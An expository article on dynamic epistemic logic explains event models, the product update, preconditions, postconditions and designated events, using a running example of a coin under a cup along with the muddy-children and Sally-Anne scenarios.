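# Event models in dynamic epistemic logic: preconditions, designated events, and how announcements, private messages and lies are represented

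## Worlds, events and the product update

Dynamic epistemic logic is the branch of modal logic that studies how knowledge and belief change when someone makes an announcement, whispers to a friend, peeks at a card or tells a lie. It adds events to epistemic logic, which describes what agents know at a single moment, both about the facts and about one another, and goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. The central tool of dynamic epistemic logic is the event model, a small diagram that shows which events might be happening and which of them each agent considers possible. A rule called the product update combines this diagram with a description of what the agents knew or believed beforehand to produce a description of what they know or believe afterwards.

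Ann shakes a cup with a coin inside and sets it upside down on the table in front of Bob. Neither can see how the coin landed. This example comes from van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2014), *The logic of ontic and epistemic change*, where the players are Anne and Bill.

### The coin as a Kripke model

The letter p stands for "the coin lies heads up". A world is one complete way things might be, with a truth value for every basic statement. Here p is the only basic statement, and the two worlds are w, where p is true, and v, where p is false. A Kripke model M consists of a set of worlds W, a valuation V that assigns each basic statement the set of worlds where it is true, and a set of arrows between worlds for each agent. An a-arrow from w to v, written w R_a v, means that at w agent a considers v possible. In the coin model, Ann (a) and Bob (b) each have all four possible arrows: from w to v, from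 v to w, and from each world to itself.

Suppose the coin landed heads. Then w is the actual world, and the pair (M,w) describes the whole situation. The semantics can do without an actual world, as Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009) point out in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*. Marking one is useful, though, because it is hard to have firm intuitions about what Ann ought to know when the story leaves out how the coin landed.

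Truth is always truth at a world. With M,w ⊨ φ for "φ is true at w in M", the clauses are:

- M,w ⊨ p if and only if w is in V(p).
- M,w ⊨ ¬φ if and only if M,w ⊨ φ fails.
- M,w ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if both φ and ψ are true at w.
- M,w ⊨ B_a φ if and only if M,u ⊨ φ for every world u such that w R_a u.

By the last clause, Ann believes φ when φ is true at every world her arrows reach. When her arrows form an equivalence relation, as they do in the coin model, logicians speak of knowledge and write K_a instead of B_a. From w, Ann's arrows reach v, where p is false, so K_a p is false at w. They also reach w itself, where ¬p is false, so K_a ¬p is false at w too. "Ann knows whether p" abbreviates K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p, so it is also false at w.

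The φ in the clause can also be a statement about what someone knows. By the same reasoning as for Ann, K_b p is false at both w and v. So ¬K_b p is true at both worlds, and K_a ¬K_b p is true at w, which means Ann knows that Bob does not know the coin lies heads up. Operators can be nested like this to any depth, and the two worlds and eight arrows determine whether each resulting formula is true. The arrows are therefore part of what distinguishes one world from another. Two worlds may agree on every basic fact and still differ because Bob's arrows from one lead to a world that his arrows from the other do not reach.

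One drawback is that an agent of this kind knows every logical consequence of what she knows, however long the proof, which no real person does. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss acknowledge this and compare their subject to the study of motion on a frictionless plane. As a practical defence, they add that someone reasoning about an opponent in a game does well to assume that the opponent has worked out everything there is to work out.

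A statement φ is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a Kripke model, φ is common knowledge at a world w when it is true at every world that can be reached from w by a finite chain of arrows, where each arrow may belong to any agent. In the coin model, it is common knowledge that neither player knows how the coin landed, because this is true at both worlds and the model has no others. General knowledge, which requires only that everyone knows φ, is sometimes not enough for people to act on. If a government switches the side of the road people drive on, and each driver hears of it without knowing whether the others have heard, no driver can safely obey the new law.

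Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss let a chain have zero arrows, so whatever is common knowledge at w is true at w, whereas van Ditmarsch and Kooi require at least one arrow. The two definitions agree for knowledge, because every world has an arrow to itself. The second is the right one for common belief, because a group can share a false belief.

### Knowledge, and belief that may be false

Whether B_a deserves the name of knowledge depends on the shape of the arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) pairs the properties of arrows with properties of agents in the standard way:

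| Arrows | Meaning | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Every world has an arrow to itself | What she knows is true |
| Transitive | If w leads to u and u to t, then w leads to t | She knows what she knows |
| Euclidean | If w leads to u and to t, then u leads to t | She knows what she does not know |
| Serial | Every world has at least one outgoing arrow | She never believes a contradiction |

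Knowledge is usually modelled with an equivalence relation, which is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and so has all four properties in the table. The relation divides the worlds into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same cell. Models of belief drop reflexivity and keep the other three properties in the table, a combination called KD45. The actual world may then lie outside the set of worlds the agent considers possible, which allows her beliefs to be false.

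In the smallest example, the coin's two worlds stay the same, but Ann has only two arrows, one from w to w and one from v to w. She might be convinced, for no good reason, that her throws always come up heads. At v the coin shows tails, so p is false, but B_a p is true because her only arrow from v leads to w, where p is true. She also believes that she believes p, since B_a B_a p is true at v. She cannot believe p ∧ ¬p, because she has an arrow from every world and no world makes p ∧ ¬p true.

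Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss show how to recover a relation of knowledge from such belief arrows. Two worlds are indistinguishable for Ann exactly when her belief arrows lead from both to the same worlds. In the example, w and v are indistinguishable because the arrows from both lead only to w. So Ann believes p at both worlds but knows it at neither, which seems right for a lucky guess. Baltag and his coauthors also stress that each of these principles can be disputed as a claim about real knowers, most obviously negative introspection ("she knows what she does not know"). The formalism doesn't require any of them, since which principles hold depends on the arrows one chooses.

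### From announcements to event models

A Kripke model represents a situation at a single moment. It took about fifteen years to work out how to represent the change from one model to the next within the logic, a history that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* traces. Jan Plaza published the first such logic in 1989. It dealt with public announcements. When someone truthfully announces φ to everyone, the update removes every world where φ is false and leaves the rest unchanged. Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld independently arrived at a similar logic in 1997. Theirs also allowed messages to a subgroup while the outsiders suspect nothing, and it allowed the message to be false. Instead of Kripke models, their semantics used a nonstandard set theory in which a set may be a member of itself.

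Baltag, Moss and Solecki presented the general construction in 1998 at a conference on rationality and knowledge. The longer version, *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (1999), begins with cases that earlier systems could not handle. In one, two children whisper to each other while a third pretends to sleep. The third child thinks she heard something but is not sure, and the other two are certain she heard nothing. The Kripke model for the outcome has 24 worlds, which makes it tedious to draw by hand, so Baltag, Moss and Solecki drew the event instead. Agents can be uncertain about what is happening in the same way that they can be uncertain about what is true, so a Kripke-style diagram can represent both. For the whispering children, the diagram of the event has four points, and a fixed rule combines it with the seven worlds of the opening situation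 to produce the 24.

The 1998 version put these diagrams directly into formulas, and some readers objected that this mixed syntax with semantics. In response, Baltag and Moss (2004), in *Logics for Epistemic Programs*, built a cleaner language whose formulas are generated from an "action signature", a pattern of arrows with blanks for the preconditions. Baltag, Moss and Solecki (2022), in *Logics for Epistemic Actions*, note the irony that others kept putting whole diagrams into formulas after they had stopped. That is still the common practice, and the notation below follows it.

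### What an event model contains

An event model E has three components:

- a finite, non-empty set of events;
- for each agent a, arrows between events, where e Q_a f means that when e occurs, agent a considers it possible that f is occurring;
- for each event e, a formula pre(e), the precondition, which must be true at a world for e to occur there.

To describe a particular occasion, one also marks the event that actually occurs, called the designated event, and writes (E,e). Some occasions require a set of designated events, but a single one is enough for the basic theory. An event's precondition limits where the event can occur, and so determines what an agent learns from its occurrence. An event with the precondition ⊤, which is true everywhere, can occur anywhere, so an agent learns nothing from it. This event is called skip and represents "nothing happened".

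An event model closely resembles a Kripke model, but has preconditions in place of a valuation. It doesn't represent who speaks or acts. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss note that an announcement in this framework has a content and an audience but no source, though they still use the term "action model" to follow the older literature. An event model also doesn't represent changes to basic facts. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi add postconditions for this purpose, so that an event can turn the coin over as well as reveal it. Purely informational events don't need postconditions.

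### The product update, clause by clause

Take a Kripke model M with actual world w, and an event model E with designated event e. The product update yields a new Kripke model M⊗E:

- **Worlds.** The pairs (u,f) such that u is a world of M, f is an event of E, and M,u ⊨ pre(f).
- **Arrows.** There is an a-arrow from (u,f) to (t,g) if and only if u R_a t and f Q_a g.
- **Facts.** A basic statement p is true at (u,f) if and only if p is true at u.
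- **Actual world.** The pair (w,e), provided that M,w ⊨ pre(e). Otherwise the update is undefined, because e could not have occurred.

The first clause makes a copy of M for every event, tags each world in the copy with that event, and removes the worlds where the event was impossible. The pair (u,f) stands for "things were as in u, and then f happened". Depending on the preconditions, the new model may be smaller than M or, as with the whispering children, much larger.

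Read from right to left, the clause for arrows keeps agents from learning more than the event reveals to them, a property usually called "no miracles". If Bob could not tell u from t, and cannot tell f from g, then he cannot tell f-after-u from g-after-t. Read from left to right, the clause keeps agents from forgetting, which is usually called "perfect recall". If Bob cannot tell two outcomes apart, they must come from worlds that he could not tell apart before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits both names to Johan van Benthem.

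The clause relies on the assumption, stated by Baltag, Moss and Solecki, that an agent's uncertainty about the world is independent of her uncertainty about the event, except that an event must be possible in the world where it occurs. When one seems to depend on the other, the modeller can represent this by adding events, but has to notice that they are needed. Suppose Bob can see what Ann is doing only if he has his glasses on, so that how well he can tell events apart depends on the world he is in. The modeller can split the event in two, one with a precondition that includes "Bob has his glasses on" and one with a precondition that denies it, and give Bob different arrows from each.

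The facts stay fixed because looking under a cup does not turn the coin over. The clause covers only basic statements. Ann's ignorance is not one, so an event may end it.

The product update also preserves some properties of the arrows. If Ann's arrows form an equivalence relation in both M and E, they form one in M⊗E, as one can check by considering the world and the event in each pair separately. Updating a model of knowledge with such an event model therefore gives another model of knowledge. Seriality can be lost, even if M and E are both serial, because the preconditions may remove every pair that Ann's arrows from a given pair could have led to.

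### Stating what is true after an event

With the product in hand, the language can talk about the future. The formula [E,e]φ means "after event e of E, φ is true", and its truth clause is:

M,w ⊨ [E,e]φ if and only if M,w ⊨ pre(e) implies M⊗E,(w,e) ⊨ φ.

To evaluate B_a φ, one follows arrows inside M, but to evaluate [E,e]φ, one builds the product model and checks φ there. Since a precondition can be any formula of the language, including one with event operators, truth and the product must be defined together, with each definition relying on earlier cases of the other.

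Because [E,e]φ is defined by an implication, it is true wherever pre(e) is false, even if φ is a contradiction. Saying that e can happen and that φ will then be true requires the dual operator ⟨E,e⟩φ, short for ¬[E,e]¬φ. This formula is true at w exactly when pre(e) is true at w and φ is true at (w,e).

### Ann looks while Bob watches

Now Ann lifts the edge of the cup and looks. Bob sees her do it but cannot see the coin, and all of this happens in plain view of both. This is a semi-private announcement, in which only Ann learns the content but everybody knows that she has learned it.

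Two events are possible. Ann sees heads in the event *heads*, which has precondition p, and tails in the event *tails*, which has precondition ¬p. She can tell the events apart, so her only arrows run from each event to itself. Bob cannot, so he has all four possible arrows. The designated event is *heads* because the coin lies heads up.

Two worlds and two events give four pairs:

| Pair | Precondition | At that world | Outcome |
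|---|---|---|---|
| (w,*heads*) | p | true | survives |
| (w,*tails*) | ¬p | false | drops out |
| (v,*heads*) | p | false | drops out |
| (v,*tails*) | ¬p | true | survives |

The new model has two worlds, (w,*heads*), where p is true, and (v,*tails*), where p is false. The first is the actual world. An agent has an arrow from one new world to another exactly when they have an arrow between the corresponding old worlds and one between the corresponding events. Before she looked, Ann had arrows between w and v in both directions, but in E she has none between *heads* and *tails*, so she keeps only the arrow from each new world to itself. Bob has arrows in both directions between w and v and between *heads* and *tails*, so he keeps all four of his.

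At (w,*heads*), Ann's only arrow leads back to (w,*heads*), where p is true. So K_a p is true, meaning that she knows the coin lies heads up. Bob has arrows to both (w,*heads*) and (v,*tails*). Since p is true at the first and false at the second, K_b p and K_b ¬p are both false.

Bob has still learned that Ann knows whether p. Ann knows p at (w,*heads*), and she knows ¬p at (v,*tails*) because her only arrow from there leads back to (v,*tails*). So K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p is true at both worlds. Bob's arrows lead only to these two worlds, so K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p) is true. He does not know which of the two she knows, since K_b K_a p fails at (v,*tails*). Because the model contains no other worlds, it is common knowledge between them that Ann knows whether p and that Bob does not.

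The new model has the same number of worlds and the same facts as the original. Ann's look changes the model only by removing two of her arrows. Deleting worlds, as Plaza's rule does, could not have produced this result, because Bob can be ignorant only if the tails world remains.

### Two ways to use the result

One can also work out what is true after an update without building the product. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss single out an equivalence that they call the Action-Knowledge Axiom and describe as a fundamental law of the dynamics of knowledge. In the present notation, [E,e]K_a φ is equivalent to "if pre(e), then for every event f with e Q_a f, K_a [E,f]φ". So what Ann will know after e depends on what she already knows about the effects of each event she considers possible when e occurs.

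In Bob's case, arrows run from *heads* to both events, so [E,*heads*]K_b p requires him to know beforehand that p will be true after *heads* and that p will be true after *tails*. He knows the first trivially, since *heads* can occur only where p is true. The second amounts to "if ¬p, then p", which is just p, and Bob does not know p. He therefore does not know p after *heads* either. Ann's only arrow from *heads* leads back to *heads*, so she needs to know only the first, trivial condition, and she comes to know p.

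If the language lacks common knowledge, equivalences of this sort can turn every formula with event operators into one without them, so the operators are convenient but add no expressive power. This no longer works when the language includes common knowledge. Baltag, Moss and Solecki explain in the 2022 paper that no equivalence of the same form exists for common knowledge after an event, so their proof system needs a special rule of inference instead.

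A product is itself a Kripke model, so it can be updated with another event. Suppose Bob now looks at the coin while Ann watches. The event model is the same as before with the roles exchanged, and again only two worlds survive, one for heads and one for tails. The first look removed Ann's link between these worlds, and the second removes Bob's. No chain of arrows leads from the actual world to any other, so p is now common knowledge, although nobody has said anything.

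Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that any two successive event models can be merged into one. The events of the merged model are pairs (f,g) with precondition pre(f) ∧ [E,f]pre(g), which means that f can occur now and g can occur after it. In the example of the two looks, the pair in which Ann sees heads and Bob then sees tails has a contradictory precondition, so it can never occur.

### One event, many starting points

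A natural objection to the event model for Ann's look is that Bob may already know what she sees. If he had secretly peeked earlier and knew that the coin lay heads up, the event model would still give him an arrow from *heads* to *tails*, as though he thought Ann might be seeing tails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection about a similar example with playing cards and concedes that it is fair. One could draw a different event model for a better-informed Bob.

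The event model can be drawn without first asking what the agents know about the world, because it represents only what they can observe of the event. The Kripke model represents what they already know. From his position at the table, Bob cannot distinguish *heads* from *tails*, so the event model has an arrow from one to the other. His earlier peek is represented in the Kripke model by the absence of an arrow from w to v. The product has an arrow only where both models have one, so the extra arrow in the event model does not affect the result. The same event model therefore gives the right answer whether Bob starts out ignorant or informed.

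The product update is mechanical, but the modeller must first supply the right event model, which can be surprisingly difficult when a scenario involves suspicion. Baltag, Moss and Solecki admit that they made several attempts before reaching the event model they published for a scenario in which one of three children openly suspects that the other two have talked.

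## Preconditions: when an event can occur and what it tells

A precondition limits where an event can occur, and so carries information. Ann learns p from the event *heads* because *heads* can occur only where p is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats a precondition as a message that the event conveys by occurring.

Only agents who recognise an event learn its precondition from it. After any event, an agent believes that at least one of the events she considered possible had a true precondition. Ann considers only *heads* possible, so she concludes p. Bob cannot tell *heads* from *tails*, so he can conclude only p ∨ ¬p, which he knew before Ann looked.

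A precondition can also restrict when an event can occur without giving anyone new information. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, starts from classical planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. In his example, a father wants to wrap a birthday present, and having the present is part of the precondition for wrapping it. Classical planning assumes a complete description of the situation, so nobody learns anything new from a successful wrapping. Preconditions become informative when the father does not know which of two post offices has the parcel. Bolander represents the father's attempt to collect it at one of them as two events, one that requires the parcel to be there and one that requires it not to be. The father can tell success from failure, so he learns where the parcel is by trying.

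### Where the event cannot occur

An event is executable at a world when its precondition is true there. Where it is not executable, [E,e]φ is vacuously true and its dual ⟨E,e⟩φ is false. With E as the event model for Ann's look, the two operators compare as follows:

| Formula | At w (heads) | At v (tails) |
|---|---|---|
| [E,*heads*]K_a p | true | true, vacuously |
| [E,*heads*]¬K_a p | false | true, vacuously |
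| ⟨E,*heads*⟩K_a p | true | false |
| ⟨E,*heads*⟩¬K_a p | false | false |

The formulas in the first two rows are both true at v, even though they describe opposite results of the same event. They don't conflict, because *heads* has no result at v. The truth of [E,*heads*]¬K_a p at v therefore doesn't mean that Ann will look and stay ignorant.

Vacuous truth is still a good convention, because it lets [E,e] follow the same basic rules as B_a. One of these rules is that if φ is true at every world of every model, so is [E,e]φ. This rule would fail if [E,e]φ were false wherever e could not occur, because even [E,*heads*]⊤ would be false at v.

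With a single designated event, the operators differ only over executability. ⟨E,e⟩φ is equivalent to pre(e) ∧ [E,e]φ, because a world and an event form at most one pair. In particular, ⟨E,e⟩⊤ is equivalent to pre(e), so the language has a formula for e being able to occur, and [E,e]⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, is equivalent to ¬pre(e). The convention also explains a condition in one of the axioms that Baltag and colleagues use. In the present notation, the axiom is that [E,e]¬φ is equivalent to "if pre(e), then ¬[E,e]φ". Without "if pre(e)", it would fail at v, as the first two rows of the table show.

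### Events that can always occur, and events that never can

An event with precondition ⊤ gives no information to an agent who recognises it, but it can change what other agents know. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi (2026), in *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, adapt an example in which Anne may or may not read a letter that reveals whether p. The event model has three events: Anne leaves the letter closed (precondition ⊤), reads that p (precondition p), or reads that ¬p (precondition ¬p). She can tell these events apart, but Bob cannot. The first event can occur at both worlds, w and v, and each of the others at only one, so the product has four worlds.

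Suppose p is true and Anne leaves the letter closed. She learns nothing, and Bob doesn't find out whether p. But Bob no longer knows that Anne is ignorant of whether p, because for all he can tell she has read the letter. The event with precondition ⊤ leaves everything as it was only if everyone recognises it.

An event with precondition ⊤ is also interchangeable with a pair of events with preconditions p and ¬p, provided that each agent's arrows to and from the two events are the same. If a hidden camera photographs the coin and nobody sees the picture, the modeller can use two events, one for each possible photograph, or use skip. Exactly one of the two photographs is possible at each world, so the products have the same shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *More on action models and the Logic of Epistemic Actions* gives a similar example of two event models that look different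 but always have equivalent results.

At the other extreme, an event with precondition p ∧ ¬p can never occur, so it contributes no pairs to any product. The modeller can delete it if it is not designated. If it is designated, then for every φ, [E,e]φ is true everywhere and ⟨E,e⟩φ is false everywhere. Baltag and colleagues define a program with the same effect, called crash, as an event model with no events.

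But people do utter contradictions. Ann can say "it's heads and it isn't", so an event model for her utterance needs a precondition that can be true. The condition under which someone can say a sentence is therefore distinct from the sentence's content.

### What must be true for Ann to say "heads"

Suppose Ann sincerely says "it's heads" aloud. The event model has one event, which both players recognise. With the obvious precondition, p, the event can occur at w in the opening model, where neither player has looked and so Ann doesn't know how the coin landed. The update then removes v, so Ann, strangely, learns from her own statement that the coin lies heads up.

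The precondition K_a p avoids this. It is false at both worlds of the opening model, so Ann cannot make the statement there. After she has looked, K_a p is true in the heads world and false in the tails world, as p is, so the two preconditions lead to the same result. They differ only where the coin may lie heads up without Ann knowing it.

K_a p is a stronger condition than sincerity, though, because a sincere speaker can be wrong. If the event requires only sincerity, the precondition should be B_a p.

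| Precondition | When Ann can say "heads" | What Bob learns |
|---|---|---|
| p | Whenever the coin lies heads up | It was heads |
| K_a p | Only when she knows it | It was heads, and she knew |
| B_a p | Whenever she believes it, rightly or wrongly | She believed it was heads |

Whether Bob also comes to believe p in the last case depends on what he thinks of Ann. The Stanford Encyclopedia works through a reduction of this kind, which here takes three steps:

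1. Bob's only arrow from e leads back to e, so [E,e]B_b p is equivalent to B_a p → B_b [E,e]p.
2. The event does not change the coin, so [E,e]p is equivalent to B_a p → p.
3. Substituting the second equivalence into the first gives B_a p → B_b(B_a p → p).

So if Ann believes p and says so, Bob comes to believe p exactly when he already believed that she would not be mistaken about it. With the precondition K_a p, the corresponding condition is B_b(K_a p → p), which is always true because knowledge implies truth. A modeller who chooses K_a p, or plain p, has thereby decided that Bob trusts Ann, while B_a p leaves the question to the Kripke model. (A liar needs yet another precondition.)

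### Preconditions that are true before and false after

Preconditions about what agents know raise a question of timing. Baltag and colleagues (1999) describe three children, two of whom, A and B, have dirty faces. Each child can see the other two faces but not their own, and all three know that at least one child is dirty. This gives seven worlds, one for each way of having at least one dirty child. A and B then truthfully announce that neither knows whether their own face is dirty.

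The precondition of the announcement is that A does not know and B does not know. It is false at two worlds, where A alone or B alone is dirty, because a child who sees two clean faces knows that their own is dirty. The update removes these worlds and leaves five. Before the update, A considered it possible that B was the only dirty child, and B considered the same of A. Now each knows that their own face is dirty, so their statement, which was true when they made it, is false.

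The product update evaluates preconditions in the old model, so there is no contradiction. An agent learns from an event that its precondition *was* true. The tense matters when the precondition describes someone's ignorance, and the smallest examples are Moore sentences ("p, but Bob doesn't know it"). It makes no difference when the precondition is a basic statement such as p, which a purely informational event cannot change.

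### Preconditions and postconditions

A precondition selects worlds, and a postcondition changes the facts in the worlds that remain. Suppose a machine leaves the coin heads up, whichever way it lay before, and both players know what the machine does. If p means that the coin lies heads up, running the machine has precondition ⊤ and a postcondition that makes p true. A truthful public announcement of p, by contrast, has precondition p and no postcondition.

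If either event occurs at w, it becomes common knowledge that the coin lies heads up. At v the announcement cannot occur, but the machine can run and turn the coin over. The product with the announcement therefore has only one world, since v is removed. The product with the machine has two worlds, with p true at both, and the players learn nothing about how the coin lay earlier.

Postconditions, like preconditions, are evaluated in the old model. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a light switch, q stands for "the light is on", and the postcondition sets q to the truth value that ¬q had before the event. Flipping the switch twice therefore restores the original value. For such an event, the axiom for basic statements becomes "[E,e]q is equivalent to pre(e) → ¬q". For purely informational events, the right-hand side is pre(e) → q.

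### What an agent can do and what she may do

If the rules of the game forbid Ann to look under the cup, she can still look, so the preconditions of *heads* and *tails* remain p and ¬p. If the modeller added "Ann is allowed to look" to both preconditions, cheating would become impossible in the model, and Bob would conclude from seeing her look that the rules permitted it. The model therefore needs to represent norms separately from preconditions.

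*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) defines obligation by assigning every world a number for how desirable it is. The value of an action is the average of these numbers over the worlds that the agent considers possible after it. Under the assumption that φ, an agent ought to perform an action if the action is executable and makes φ true, and no alternative has a higher value. Executability is thus necessary for obligation but not sufficient. The paper leaves permission and prohibition to future work.

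His main example is a known puzzle about ten miners, all in one of two flooding shafts. A rescuer who does not know which shaft they are in has enough sandbags to block one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking either shaft saves five on average, so the rescuer ought to block neither.

Each world in this example already specifies how many miners survive. Blocking neither shaft has the precondition that nine survive, and blocking shaft A has the precondition that the miners are in A and ten survive, or that they are in B and none do. Cignarale acknowledges that his preconditions also represent the effects of an action, and keeps the term "precondition" to match the literature. No world satisfies both of these preconditions, so the two actions are never executable at the same world, although the puzzle depends on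 the rescuer being free to choose between them. Cignarale reads the worlds as outcomes in the rescuer's own simulation of what might happen. On that reading, "executable" no longer means that an action could occur in the present situation. Postconditions would represent the effects more naturally, and all three actions could then have precondition ⊤, but the desirability of a world would have to change with the event, which the logic does not currently allow.

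### Is a true precondition enough?

In the standard semantics, an event can occur wherever its precondition is true, and nothing else is required. This is a strong assumption because it implies, for instance, that a public announcement with precondition p can occur at a world w where p is true even if nobody at the table has looked at the coin.

Often the modeller can repair this by strengthening the precondition, as with K_a p above. Rules about the past are more awkward. Suppose each player may look only once, and the machine enforces this by locking the cup. Whether Ann can look then depends on whether she has looked before, which the worlds of the coin model don't record. The modeller has to add a basic statement such as "Ann has looked", use a postcondition to make it true when she looks, and include its negation in the preconditions of looking.

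The alternative is to describe the possible histories directly. Epistemic temporal logic does this with linear or branching timelines and adds what agents can observe. *Merging frameworks for interaction* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy, Hoshi and colleagues, 2009) examines how it relates to dynamic epistemic logic. In a branching model, an event can occur at some point only if a branch there contains it, so the modeller can leave an event out even where its precondition is true. Then ⟨E,e⟩⊤ is no longer equivalent to pre(e). The axiom "[E,e]p is equivalent to pre(e) → p" also fails, because where pre(e) is true but no branch contains e, [E,e]p is vacuously true even if p is false.

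A true precondition also does not force an event to occur. In the letter example, Anne can read the letter or leave it closed at w, so two events have true preconditions there. Bolander notes two interpretations of such cases. In some work on classical planning, both events happen in parallel, while in dynamic epistemic logic only one happens and the product contains a separate pair for each possibility.

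The standard theory also assumes that events are instantaneous, so it cannot describe how agents change their minds about one event while another is under way. A more general product update drops this assumption and includes the standard update as a special case.

### Preconditions that mention event models

Any formula can serve as a precondition, including one that contains an event model. Suppose Bob tells Ann, "If you look and see heads, you'll know it's heads." If he says only what he knows, the precondition of his remark is K_b[E,*heads*]K_a p, where E is the event model for Ann's look. The definition looks circular, since formulas can contain event models and event models contain formulas.

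Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi avoid the circle by building both in stages:

- The first formulas are those of ordinary epistemic logic, without event operators.
- The first event models have only these formulas as preconditions.
- At each later stage, formulas may contain event models from earlier stages, and event models may use formulas from earlier stages as preconditions.
- The full language contains everything that appears at some finite stage.

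The event model for Ann's look belongs to the first stage, because its preconditions are p and ¬p. The formula [E,*heads*]K_a p comes next, followed by the event model for Bob's remark. No event model can appear in one of its own preconditions, because the preconditions must be defined before the model is. This rules out, for example, an event e in a model E with the precondition [E,e]¬K_b p, "after this very event, Bob will not know p".

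The stages also keep the definition of truth from being circular. Whether e can occur depends on the truth of a formula from an earlier stage, so after finitely many steps no event operators remain to be evaluated. Cignarale takes a similar precaution by not allowing his obligation operator in preconditions.

### Action signatures

Staging removes the circularity, but the formulas still contain diagrams. This prompted the complaint that they mix syntax with semantics, since a formula should be a string of symbols and a diagram belongs with the structures that formulas describe. Baltag and colleagues compare this to putting a finite automaton, an abstract machine that recognises patterns of text, inside a regular expression, a string that describes such a pattern. They do not share the objection, but they answer it with action signatures.

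A signature has arrows but no preconditions. Its points are called action types and come in a fixed order σ₁, …, σₙ. To describe an event, one writes a type followed by n formulas, which are the preconditions of the n types in order. The signature for Ann's look has two types, which Ann can tell apart but Bob cannot. The string σ₁ p ¬p stands for the event in which she sees heads, and σ₂ p ¬p for the one in which she sees tails. If q is a statement about a second coin, σ₁ q ¬q describes the same kind of look at that coin. The formula [σ₁ p ¬p]K_a p means the same as [E,*heads*]K_a p but is an ordinary string of symbols. Circularity cannot arise here either, because each precondition is shorter than the formula that contains it.

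Signatures also make it possible to compare kinds of communication. Baltag and Moss assign a signature to each variety of event, such as public announcements or completely private ones, and a language to each family of signatures. We can then ask whether one language can express something another cannot. The signature for public announcements has a single type that everyone recognises. The signature for a completely private announcement to Ann has two types, the announcement and skip. When the announcement occurs, Bob considers only skip possible.

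Without common knowledge, the public and private languages are equally expressive, because event operators can be eliminated from both. Baltag and colleagues prove that this changes when common knowledge is added, since the private language then contains a formula that is not equivalent to any formula, or even any set of formulas, in the public language. In the coin example, this formula is true when Ann can receive the private message p and afterwards some chain of her arrows leads to a world where Bob considers ¬p possible.

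## Designated events: marking what actually happens

Arrows represent what each agent considers possible, so when Ann looks under the cup and sees heads, Bob has an arrow from *heads* to *tails* even though *tails* is not happening. The preconditions and arrows would be the same if the coin had landed tails up, so the modeller marks *heads* as the designated event to show which event actually occurs.

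The mark and an arrow can each occur without the other. One of Bob's arrows leads to *tails*, but *tails* is not marked. If Ann peeks while Bob is out of the room and he suspects nothing, her peek is marked, but none of his arrows lead to it.

*Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) shows the difference with a story that psychologists use to test whether children can reason about what others know. A marble lies in a basket. Sally leaves the room, and everyone knows that another girl may move the marble to a box. The event model has two events, *stay* and *move*. Both have the precondition that the marble is in the basket, and *move* has the postcondition that the marble is no longer there. Sally cannot tell the events apart, but the other girl and a watching child can.

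The watching child sees the girl move the marble, so the child's version of the model designates *move* alone. Sally has to allow for both events, so her version designates both. The two versions have the same events, preconditions, postconditions and arrows.

### Several marks at once

A multi-pointed event model (E,E_d) is an event model E together with a set E_d of designated events. A multi-pointed Kripke model (M,W_d) likewise has a set W_d of designated worlds. A single-pointed model is the special case in which the set has one element. The product update builds worlds, arrows and facts as before, and adds a rule for the marks:

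W_d′ = {(w,e) in M⊗E : w ∈ W_d and e ∈ E_d}.

A pair in the product is designated exactly when its world and its event are both designated. A formula is true in (M,W_d) when it is true at every designated world, so in a multi-pointed model a formula and its negation can both fail to be true. If w and v are both designated in the coin model, for example, neither p nor ¬p is true in the model as a whole.

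Bolander, in the slides *Epistemic and doxastic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, gives an example that shows why the marks are needed. Ann looks at the coin and then either turns it over or leaves it. Bob sees that she is doing this, but he sees neither the coin nor her choice. There are four events, because she may see heads or tails and may keep or turn the coin. Ann can tell all four apart and Bob can tell none of them apart. Suppose Ann decides to turn the coin only if it shows tails. Before she looks, both w and v are designated:

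| World before | Event | Coin afterwards | Designated |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (heads) | *heads-keep* | heads | yes |
| w (heads) | *heads-turn* | tails | no |
| v (tails) | *tails-keep* | tails | no |
| v (tails) | *tails-turn* | heads | yes |

At both designated worlds the coin lies heads up and Ann knows it, but Bob doesn't, because his arrows also lead to the two worlds where the coin shows tails. Ann's plan therefore achieves "Ann knows p and Bob does not".

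The proposition p is false at two of the product's four worlds. Those two worlds have to stay in the model as possibilities for Bob, because he would know p if they were removed. But they must not be designated, because Ann's plan would fail if the goal had to be true at every world.

### Truth after every designated event

De Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, extend the event operator to sets in the natural way:

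M,w ⊨ [E,E_d]φ if and only if M,w ⊨ [E,e]φ for every e in E_d.

The formula [E,E_d]φ is true at w when φ holds after every designated event that is executable at w. Designated events that cannot occur at w make no difference, because [E,e]φ is vacuously true for them. The dual, ⟨E,E_d⟩φ, is true at w when φ holds after at least one executable designated event.

With several designated events, the two operators can differ even where a designated event can occur. In the letter example, let all three events be designated, and let p be true. Anne can then leave the letter closed or read that p, and she comes to know p only if she reads it. So ⟨E,E_d⟩K_a p is true, because she may learn p, but [E,E_d]K_a p is false, because she is not guaranteed to.

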